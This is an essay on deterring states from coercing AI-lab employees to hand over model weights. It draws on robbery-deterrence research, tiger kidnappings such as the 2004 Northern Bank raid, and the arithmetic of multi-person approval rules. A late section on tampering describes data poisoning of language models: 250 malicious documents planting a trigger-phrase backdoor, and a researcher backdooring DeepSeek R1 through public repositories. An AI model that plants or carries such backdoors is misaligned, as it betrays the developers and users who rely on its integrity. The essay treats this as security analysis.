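Robberies on New York's subway in 1965 suggest that a security measure's reputation can deter robbers even when the measure isn't in force. In April the mayor ordered the transit police nearly tripled, to put officers on every train and in every station between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Newspapers covered the change heavily. During those hours, robberies of the transit authority, mostly of clerks in token booths, fell from 23 in the first quarter to three in the second. During the other sixteen hours, when police numbers hadn't changed, they fell from 22 to two.

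Chaiken and colleagues call this a "phantom effect" and attribute it to robbers not knowing the details of the new patrols. It lasted about eight months. By the last quarter of 1965, daytime robberies of the transit authority had risen back to 11, compared with two at night. The impression of more police deterred robbers for a while, but the effect lasted only where there really were more police.

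Shane Johnson and Kate Bowers studied publicity directly in *Opportunity Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2003), which covered 21 burglary-reduction schemes in the north of England. Publicity was associated with larger falls in burglary, even after they controlled for the intensity of each scheme's other work. This supports the view that an announcement has an effect of its own. But the publicity was not randomly assigned. The schemes also protected houses, and deciding whether to break into an empty building is quite different from deciding whether to threaten a person.

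In *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention* (2002), Martha Smith, Ronald Clarke and Ken Pease reviewed published evaluations of crime prevention measures and found that, in about two in five of those with suitable data, crime began to fall before the measure started. Offenders in some of these cases were probably responding to rumours or press coverage, since the measure was not yet in place.

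Officials often act after an unusually bad period that would have eased anyway, and some businesses install equipment before the official start date. The fall in Vancouver's robberies from 2014 could therefore be an early effect of the safes or an ordinary decline that makes the safes look more effective. Existing pharmacies also had three years to comply, so the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's signs and its print, radio and television advertisements may have contributed to the fall after the launch.

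A control that robbers can't see may not deter them. Schnelle (1979) evaluated alarms that went off when a clerk handed over bait money from the cash drawer and found no deterrence. This suggests that a developer's controls will do little to prevent threats against its staff if nobody has heard of them.

It also suggests that a developer might get some early benefit by announcing controls it hadn't finished. Crow and Bull warn against this kind of bluff. Clerks change jobs and chat with friendly strangers, so false signs get found out, and a robber who has learned that one store's sign was a lie may beat a clerk elsewhere who truly can't open the safe. They based the warning on their work with former robbers and had no data on how often this happens. Still, one developer's bluff could harm another developer's staff in the same way.

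### Families who can't pay a ransom

Kidnapping is closer than robbery to the threat against an engineer, because the criminal holds one person to put pressure on another. Italy tried to deter kidnappers by making ransoms impossible to pay. A 1991 law required prosecutors to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and close relatives, and banned insurance against ransom demands.

Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy, but it had peaked in the late 1970s and had already fallen a long way before the 1991 law. Police had broken up many of the gangs. Comparing the years before and after the law therefore overstates its effect.

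Some kidnappers carried on despite the law. In January 1992 a gang in Sardinia took seven-year-old Farouk Kassam, held him for about six months and cut off part of his ear. In 1997 another gang kidnapped the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini, mutilated him in the same way, and freed him after nearly eight months. His family reportedly paid with official consent. Families could borrow from friends whose accounts weren't frozen, and magistrates could allow a payment to help an investigation. The law made paying harder but not impossible, so a gang still had a reason to increase the pressure until somebody found a way to pay.

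The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police, because reporting it froze the money. A limit that is always in force, such as an approval rule for copying weights, doesn't have this drawback, because reporting a threat doesn't trigger it.

The United States has long refused to make concessions to people who hold Americans hostage, partly on the theory that this protects other Americans. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, found little solid evidence that the policy deters kidnappings. Kidnappers often take whoever is within reach, and some want publicity or political leverage more than money. He still saw other reasons for the policy, such as keeping money from terrorists.

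However, Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. Both findings can be true, because paying may encourage kidnappers to take more hostages even if a promise not to pay doesn't persuade them to leave a particular nationality alone.

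A government that refuses to pay ransoms can change its mind, but a bus driver can't open a locked fare box. McNaughton described this in 1962 as the difference between "you may not" and "you can not". A kidnapper can bet that the government will give in, especially if the hostage's parents are on television. Since 2015 the American government has also told families that it won't prosecute them for paying a ransom themselves. Refusal policies have a poor or disputed record as deterrents, and locked fare boxes worked much better. Rules that merely forbid staff to copy weights are like refusal policies, because staff can still break them.

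### How much a state resembles a robber

Convenience-store robbers in a 1986 survey reported by La Vigne (1994) said they looked for a remote area, a lone clerk and no customers. Many stores fit that description, so a sign at one store announcing a limit only has to make another store look like a better target. A state that wants a frontier model has only a handful of developers to choose from, and fewer if it wants the best one. If every developer limits what its staff can hand over, the state can't easily switch to another.

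The state also wants far more than a robber does. The stores deterred robbers by reducing how much they could take. In research on 7-Eleven that Clarke and McGrath cite, most of the robbers interviewed said they wouldn't take the risk for less than about $100. A developer's controls reduce only the chance of getting the weights, not their value. In the two years after betting shops got cash boxes, their average loss fell to roughly a quarter of its old level, and robberies fell by more than half. In the earlier invented example, the same cut would leave the state an expected gain of $25 million, against a cost of $5 million. The state wouldn't stop until its expected gain fell to a twentieth of the old level.

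The risks differ too. Crow and Bull reasoned that $35 wasn't worth five years to life in prison. An official who, in his own country, blocks a travel permit for an engineer's brother risks no such punishment, so the fear of prison, which accounted for much of the deterrence in the stores, is almost absent.

A five-minute delay at a pharmacy defeats a robber who plans to leave within two, but a state can hold an employee's relative in prison for a year. The pharmacy results are therefore weak evidence about whether waiting periods protect against coercion. The locked fare box is a better model because the driver couldn't get the money out however long the robber waited.

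Robbers read the warning at the door just before they decide, but news of Victoria's new safes still seems to have taken a year or so to reach them. An intelligence officer who picks an engineer's family from a file sees no such warning, and he may have told his superiors that the engineer is promising before anyone mentions the developer's announcement. The developer would have to get its message to him months earlier, through channels it can only guess at.

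In other respects, the comparison understates what an announcement might do. Many robbers were young and acted on little information. Subway robbers, for example, stayed away from stations in the daytime even though no extra police were there. Yet robbers still responded to visible limits. A state has analysts, sources and time to find out whether a limit is real, so it should respond more reliably to a true limit and recognize a false one sooner than the eight months it took New York's robbers.

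Lab staff differ most from store clerks in what they can offer an attacker. A clerk who can't open the safe still has $35 in the register, and Crow and Bull advised clerks to hand it over, obey, and let the robber go quickly. An engineer who can't deliver the weights has nothing smaller to hand over that would end the encounter. Cryptocurrency holders with empty wallets are in the same position, and some attackers have tortured or killed them. Bank staff whose families a gang is holding hostage are also in this position if the bank has made it impossible for them to open the vault alone.

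## Whether the pressure would move to groups of employees or to other prizes

Critics of the proposal expect a state to coerce several employees, just as a gang that can't get what it wants from one bank employee can take a second employee's family as well. If an AI developer announces that no individual can deliver its model weights, ordinary engineers become less useful to a coercer, but the keyholders, whose approvals release the weights, become more useful. A state might also demand something other than the weights that one person can still provide.

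### Two families in Belfast

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals hold someone hostage to make another person commit a crime. The name comes from the way they stalk their victims beforehand. *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006), from the risk-intelligence company RANE, traces the method to the Irish Republican Army, which used it to force people to plant truck bombs.

On 19 December 2004, armed men went to the homes of two keyholders for the main vault at Northern Bank's headquarters in Belfast. At Kevin McMullan's house they posed as police officers and told him a relative had died in a car crash, according to AP's *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*. They put a gun to his head and drove his wife away blindfolded. Other gang members took over the house of his colleague Chris Ward and held Ward's parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend. They drove Ward to McMullan's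 house, where the gang questioned McMullan at length about the bank's security, Ward recalled in The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*.

Both men went to work at noon on Monday as if nothing had happened. That evening Ward carried more than £1 million out in a bag and gave it to a man in the street, a trial run that showed the gang nobody had called the police. A van then came to the vehicle entrance. McMullan and Ward triggered the codes that opened an outer and an inner steel door, and loaded the van twice. No robber entered the building. The police heard about the theft about three hours after the van had gone.

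The gang took about £26.5 million. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which the British and Irish governments had set up to report on paramilitary groups, concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible, but the IRA denied it.

Almost two years later, RANE was still recommending that businesses require two people to open a vault, reasoning that kidnappers would then have to run two operations at once or choose another target. The Belfast gang had already run two operations at once. A state would find this easier in one respect, because it can detain an engineer's relatives who live in its territory without breaking into a house.

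### How the Irish banks responded

In February 2009 a gang in Ireland seized the girlfriend of a junior Bank of Ireland employee and two of the couple's relatives. The gang gave him a photograph of the hostages being held at gunpoint to show his colleagues. Nobody had threatened the colleagues themselves, but they helped him collect more than €7 million because they wanted the hostages to live.

This is an awkward case for multi-party authorisation, because the gang had to coerce only one person, whose colleagues then helped out of pity. IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), a trade article that draws on the consultancy Control Risks, had warned a year earlier that gangs pick employees who can talk their colleagues into helping. It described two-person controls on the same site as less effective against tiger kidnapping than against other robberies. A keyholder at an AI developer might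 likewise approve an export of the weights after a colleague shows her a picture of his mother in a cell.

Later in 2009 the heads of Ireland's main banks agreed to limit how much cash staff could reach and to require more people to open a vault. The Irish Times' *Banks agree measures to tackle kidnappings* quotes a source who said that needing more permissions would slow ransoms and "ultimately deter the gangs". *'Tiger' kidnapping measures agreed*, also in The Irish Times, reports that the justice minister, Dermot Ahern, acknowledged that people naturally want to do everything they can for a colleague in this position. He hoped to persuade them that following the procedures was the best way to help.

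That same week a gang had taken the wife of Adrian Ronan, a Bank of Ireland official in Kilkenny, and demanded €3 million from his branch. Only after the kidnapping had begun did the gang learn, when he told them by phone, that he could get only about €200,000. They were furious, but they abandoned the robbery soon afterwards. This is about the best outcome that a true "I can't" could have produced at that stage, and far better than the murder of the cryptocurrency couple whose wallets held too little. Still, at some point a gunman had fired a shot over Mary Ronan's head, the gang had threatened to kneecap her and her husband, and their three young children had lived through it.

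It is unclear whether the banks' measures reduced the number of kidnappings. In October 2010 the government was still urging banks to prevent staff under duress from reaching large sums. According to a parliamentary reply (Oireachtas, 2010), the only way to stop these robberies, and so protect employees and their families, was to make them fail. In December 2015 criminals attacked a cash-in-transit worker and his family. His union, SIPTU (2015), complained that there were compulsory rules for protecting the cash, vans and buildings but no similar rules for preparing the workers.

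### What a larger approval group changes

If each person a state approaches has a 30% chance of reporting it, an approach to one person stays secret 70% of the time. If three people decide independently, approaches to all three stay secret 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Everyone in the group also has to cooperate. In the earlier invented example, a threat makes an employee cooperate half the time, the weights are worth $1 billion to the state, each approach costs $1 million, and exposure costs another $40 million. Suppose that a group with all the approvals it needs gets the weights out 20% of the time once everyone cooperates, the figure used earlier for one employee under weak controls.

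| People who must cooperate | Chance that nobody reports | Chance that all cooperate | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | $100 million | $13 million |
| 2 | 49% | 25% | $50 million | $22 million |
| 3 | 34% | 12.5% | $25 million | $29 million |
| 4 | 24% | 6.25% | $12.5 million | $34 million |

With these numbers the state would threaten two people but not three. If the rule requires three approvals and the requester can't approve his own request, the state would have to threaten four people, and the attempt looks clearly not worthwhile.

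A group of three would only narrowly deter the state, though. If the weights were worth $2 billion, the expected gain would double to $50 million and the state would go ahead. Even at the original value, it could approach people one at a time and stop as soon as somebody refused. It would then make 1.75 approaches on average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), with a 52.5% chance of exposure. The expected cost would fall to about $23 million, just below the expected gain of $25 million. A developer could therefore truthfully convince the state that no individual can deliver the weights, and the state could still expect to gain by threatening a group of three.

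### When the threats are connected

The multiplication assumes that each person decides independently whether to report, which is doubtful when the same state is threatening all of them. In Belfast the gang kept Ward and McMullan together overnight, and each knew that raising the alarm could get the other's family killed as well as his own. The bank had a confidential helpline for this situation, but Ward said afterwards that if you phoned it, "your family were gone".

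A state also chooses whom to threaten. Suppose half of the candidates would never report, because the state already has a parent or child within reach, and the other half would report 60% of the time. The average is still 30%, but a state that can tell the two halves apart will pick all three people from the half that never reports, which raises its chance of secrecy from 34% to 100%. Even a state that can't tell them apart gains if its three targets happen to be alike, for instance because their families all live in one city. Half the time none of them would report, and half the time each would report with a probability of 60%, so the threats stay secret 53% of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4³).

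Connections between employees can also help the developer. If one employee reports coercion, the developer can freeze exports and warn every other keyholder, and colleagues who hear about the report may come forward too. Pressure from a state also tends to last for weeks or months, which gives employees more time to report it than Ward had. He had about a day, with a gang phoning him throughout.

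Ahern told bank staff that reporting early was in their own interest, because otherwise the gang alone would decide what happened to their relatives. This argument is less persuasive to an engineer whose sister is in a foreign prison, because the FBI can't rescue her. He would have more reason to report if he could expect help in return, such as diplomatic pressure or a visa for a relative who can still leave. Without that, 30% may be too high.

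### Choosing and hiding the keyholders

For each state likely to want the weights, a developer can count the keyholders whom that state could seriously threaten, and choose keyholders so that the count stays below the number of approvals required.

Adding spare keyholders protects against lost key shares but makes it more likely that a state could put pressure on enough of them to approve an export. If any three keyholders can approve an export, and each has an independent 20% chance of having family or other ties within a particular state's reach, the chance that at least three of them do is 6% with five keyholders, 15% with seven and 44% with twelve. A developer that adds spares should probably also raise the number of approvals required.

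To apply the test, the developer has to ask staff about their relatives, which the proposal was supposed to make less necessary. The test is somewhat fairer than ordinary vetting because it applies to the mix of keyholders and doesn't bar anyone just for having a mother in Shanghai. But the developer may have to turn away the third volunteer with family there, and that person could reasonably feel distrusted. The developer can reduce the problem, though not remove it, by requiring approvals from different offices and kinds of job, so that one group of friends or one management chain can't supply them all.

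At Ward's trial, the prosecution argued that knowing the keyholders and their rota was an "essential prerequisite" of the raid, and alleged that Ward had altered the rota (The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*). The case collapsed and the court found him not guilty (The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses*). The point about the rota still holds, because any gang would need to know who was on duty before choosing a night.

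A developer can choose approvers at random after a request arrives, so there is no rota to steal. If a state controls three of seven keyholders and the system picks three at random, the chance of picking those three is 1 in 35. The state would need 24 requests for an even chance of success, and honest keyholders would see almost all of them.

Choosing keyholders at random works only if a hardware security module holds the whole key and controls whose approval counts. Under Shamir's method, any three shares rebuild the key, so three coerced keyholders could bypass the rota together, whether or not they were on duty. A developer that divides its key this way should keep the shares in devices that release them only to the module, which can then enforce the random choice.

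Training can reveal who the keyholders are. According to the Belfast prosecution, the gang knew that McMullan had attended a lecture on kidnapping the week before, and told him to forget what he had learned there. If a developer trains only its keyholders to handle coercion, anyone who finds out who attended also finds out who the keyholders are, so it is safer to train everybody.

IFSEC Insider recommends putting approvers somewhere else, with a clear procedure for signalling duress, and notes that some firms have security guards report to a central manager so that a coerced site manager can't give them orders. An approver in another city who has never met the requester is less likely to give in to a photograph, but she also knows less about his work and will need more time to judge whether the request makes sense. Exports of frontier weights should be rare, so the extra hours seem worth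 it.

IFSEC Insider also reports that supervisors and office staff with regular access to money are at greater risk than senior managers. A developer that provides home security only for its executives may therefore leave the more likely targets unprotected.

### Know-how that one person can still hand over

An engineer who can't deliver the weights still knows things that a state wants. Revealing them may not end the threat, since the state can demand more.

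His technical know-how is probably the most valuable of these. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, applies the five-level scheme from RAND's work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a year's worth of insights would let a state train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

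An approval rule can't protect this knowledge the way it protects weights. An engineer who helped design a training method can't credibly claim not to know how it works. Some insights can be passed on in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could get them. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

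In the invented example, suppose a threatened engineer's know-how is worth $50 million to the state and he gives it up half the time. Before the developer limits access to the weights, the state expects to gain $100 million from the weights and $25 million from the know-how. Afterwards, it expects $1 million from the weights and the same $25 million from the know-how. The limit cuts the expected gain by almost four-fifths, but the remaining $26 million is twice the $13 million cost of an approach, so the officer still threatens the engineer and asks for the know-how instead.

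The main reply is that a state rarely needs threats to get know-how. Only a few people can release the weights, but hundreds understand the training methods, and some will share them for money, for a better job or in casual conversation. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files without anybody threatening him. If a state can get most of the $50 million in know-how from willing people, threatening an unwilling employee adds little, and a limit on who can release the weights removes most of the reason to coerce him.

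This reply is weaker for secrets that few people know. RAND's main recommendation for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what their job requires, so fewer people see the whole. This helps against careless talk and bribery. But if only four people understand a breakthrough, a state that fails to bribe any of them has a reason to threaten them. Ideally, each of the four would know only a part that is useless alone, but researchers need to understand how the parts fit together. RAND expects strict compartmentalisation to change how organisations work, and possibly to restrict researchers' travel and communication.

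RAND also notes that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth security level and its insights only at the second, if it thinks the weights face the greater danger. But that difference gives a state a reason to pursue the insights instead of the weights.

### Information about colleagues and systems

A coerced engineer can also help the state find a better target. He may know who approves exports, which colleague has gambling debts, and which old server nobody has patched. The Belfast gang sought such details. It already knew about McMullan's lecture, and once inside his house it asked him where the panic buttons were and what procedures the bank followed.

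In the cases behind IFSEC Insider's article, bank robbers who got information from an employee but went in without them mostly failed, because they couldn't switch off the alarms or open the safes. An intelligence service with expert hackers would make better use of such information. A developer can't stop people knowing their colleagues, but it can make the information less useful by fixing the server and choosing approvers at random.

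### Tampering with a model

A state might also want to damage or alter a model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might write insecure code whenever it recognises an American contractor's software. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the likely attackers, alongside states, terrorist groups and AI agents with harmful aims.

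Tampering needn't involve taking anything out, so neither a cap on outgoing data nor a rule about exports would detect it. It can also be small. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off) in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, but the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size in that range. One engineer who chooses training data could add 250 documents in a morning.

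A state may not need an insider, however. The same paper describes a security researcher who backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by putting text in public code repositories that the developer later used for training. A state that can plant data from outside has less need to threaten someone inside, except to find out how the developer filters its data. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage by states unlikely now but plausible once AI becomes central to weapons.

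The limit on individuals extends fairly naturally to tampering. RAND already asks for two approvals for changes to sensitive code, and a developer could apply the same rule to training data and to the commands that start a training run. It could then also announce that nobody can alter a frontier model alone. That claim would be harder to make true than the one about weights, because many people contribute data, a reviewer can't read billions of documents, and an approver might read a poisoned file without noticing anything wrong.

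### Whether attacks move or disappear

When one target becomes harder to attack, offenders sometimes move to others, which criminologists call displacement. Sometimes the opposite happens, and crime also falls at unprotected targets nearby. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 comparisons they could make, and the opposite in 27%. In the 13 studies detailed enough to compare the two amounts, less crime tended to move nearby than was prevented. The robberies on New York's buses and subway fit this pattern.

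These figures are not a reliable guide to what states would do. The offenders were mostly local thieves, many of whom took whatever was easy, while an intelligence service may have orders to get one particular model and years to do it. Most of the studies also tested for crime moving to the next street. They were less able to detect a change in the type of crime, but a state that gave up on threats would be likely to turn to hacking or bribery.

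Tiger kidnapping is a closer comparison because it takes planning, but the evidence is poor. IFSEC Insider lists seven reported cases in the United Kingdom in 2001 and 20 in 2006, with fast-food chains and busy shops joining banks as targets. Some gangs may have moved to shops because banks had become harder to rob. But displacement alone can't explain why the total almost tripled, and the article suggests that less skilled criminals had copied the method. In Northern Ireland, the Independent Monitoring Commission blamed the Provisional IRA for robbing a wholesaler, a supermarket and a cigarette delivery in the seven months before the Northern Bank raid. If it was right, that group moved from easier targets to a harder one.

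Displacement also affects developers and employees' families differently. If a state bribes a willing colleague or goes back to hacking instead of threatening an engineer's father, the developer may be no safer, but the father is. Displacement harms families when the state threatens another employee's relatives instead.

### Whether staff gain from a harder operation

Defenders of the proposal argue that having to coerce several people makes a state's operation slower and more exposed, which benefits staff even if some operations still go ahead. According to RANE, controlling several people in different places takes more surveillance, which gives the victims more chances to notice it. More can also go wrong. In October 2006, a gang in west Dublin fled when a relative it hadn't expected heard the struggle and confronted it.

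But each operation that does go ahead hurts more people. If a state threatens three families at once instead of one, staff as a whole are better off only if the rule prevents more than two thirds of operations. If it approaches people one at a time and stops at the first refusal, it threatens 1.75 families on average, and preventing 43% of operations is enough. Nobody has data on how many operations such a rule prevents. In the invented example, the share prevented is near the threshold for three people and well above it for four, which is a reason to require more approvals than the security of the weights alone would suggest.

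Making clear that no individual can deliver the weights leaves several thousand employees who could never approve an export less worth threatening, and perhaps seven keyholders more so. Others may feel threatened too. After the Belfast raid, up to 40 headquarters staff asked to move to other branches because they feared the gang had their personal details, according to The Irish Times' *Belfast bank raid hostage speaks of ordeal*.

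So the critics are right that the announcement protects ordinary employees partly by making other people the more obvious targets. A developer can at least make sure those people have agreed to the risk. It can ask for volunteers, tell them plainly what dangers the job might involve, pay for their families' security, and let them resign without giving a reason. Firefighters accept a similar bargain, but volunteers can't accept it on behalf of their relatives, who may also be threatened.

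Short terms would spread the risk. But if keyholders' names are secret, a former keyholder can't easily prove he has stepped down, and a state working from an old list may threaten him for an approval he can no longer give. The developer could announce, without naming anyone, that keyholders serve for a limited time and lose all their powers when it ends.
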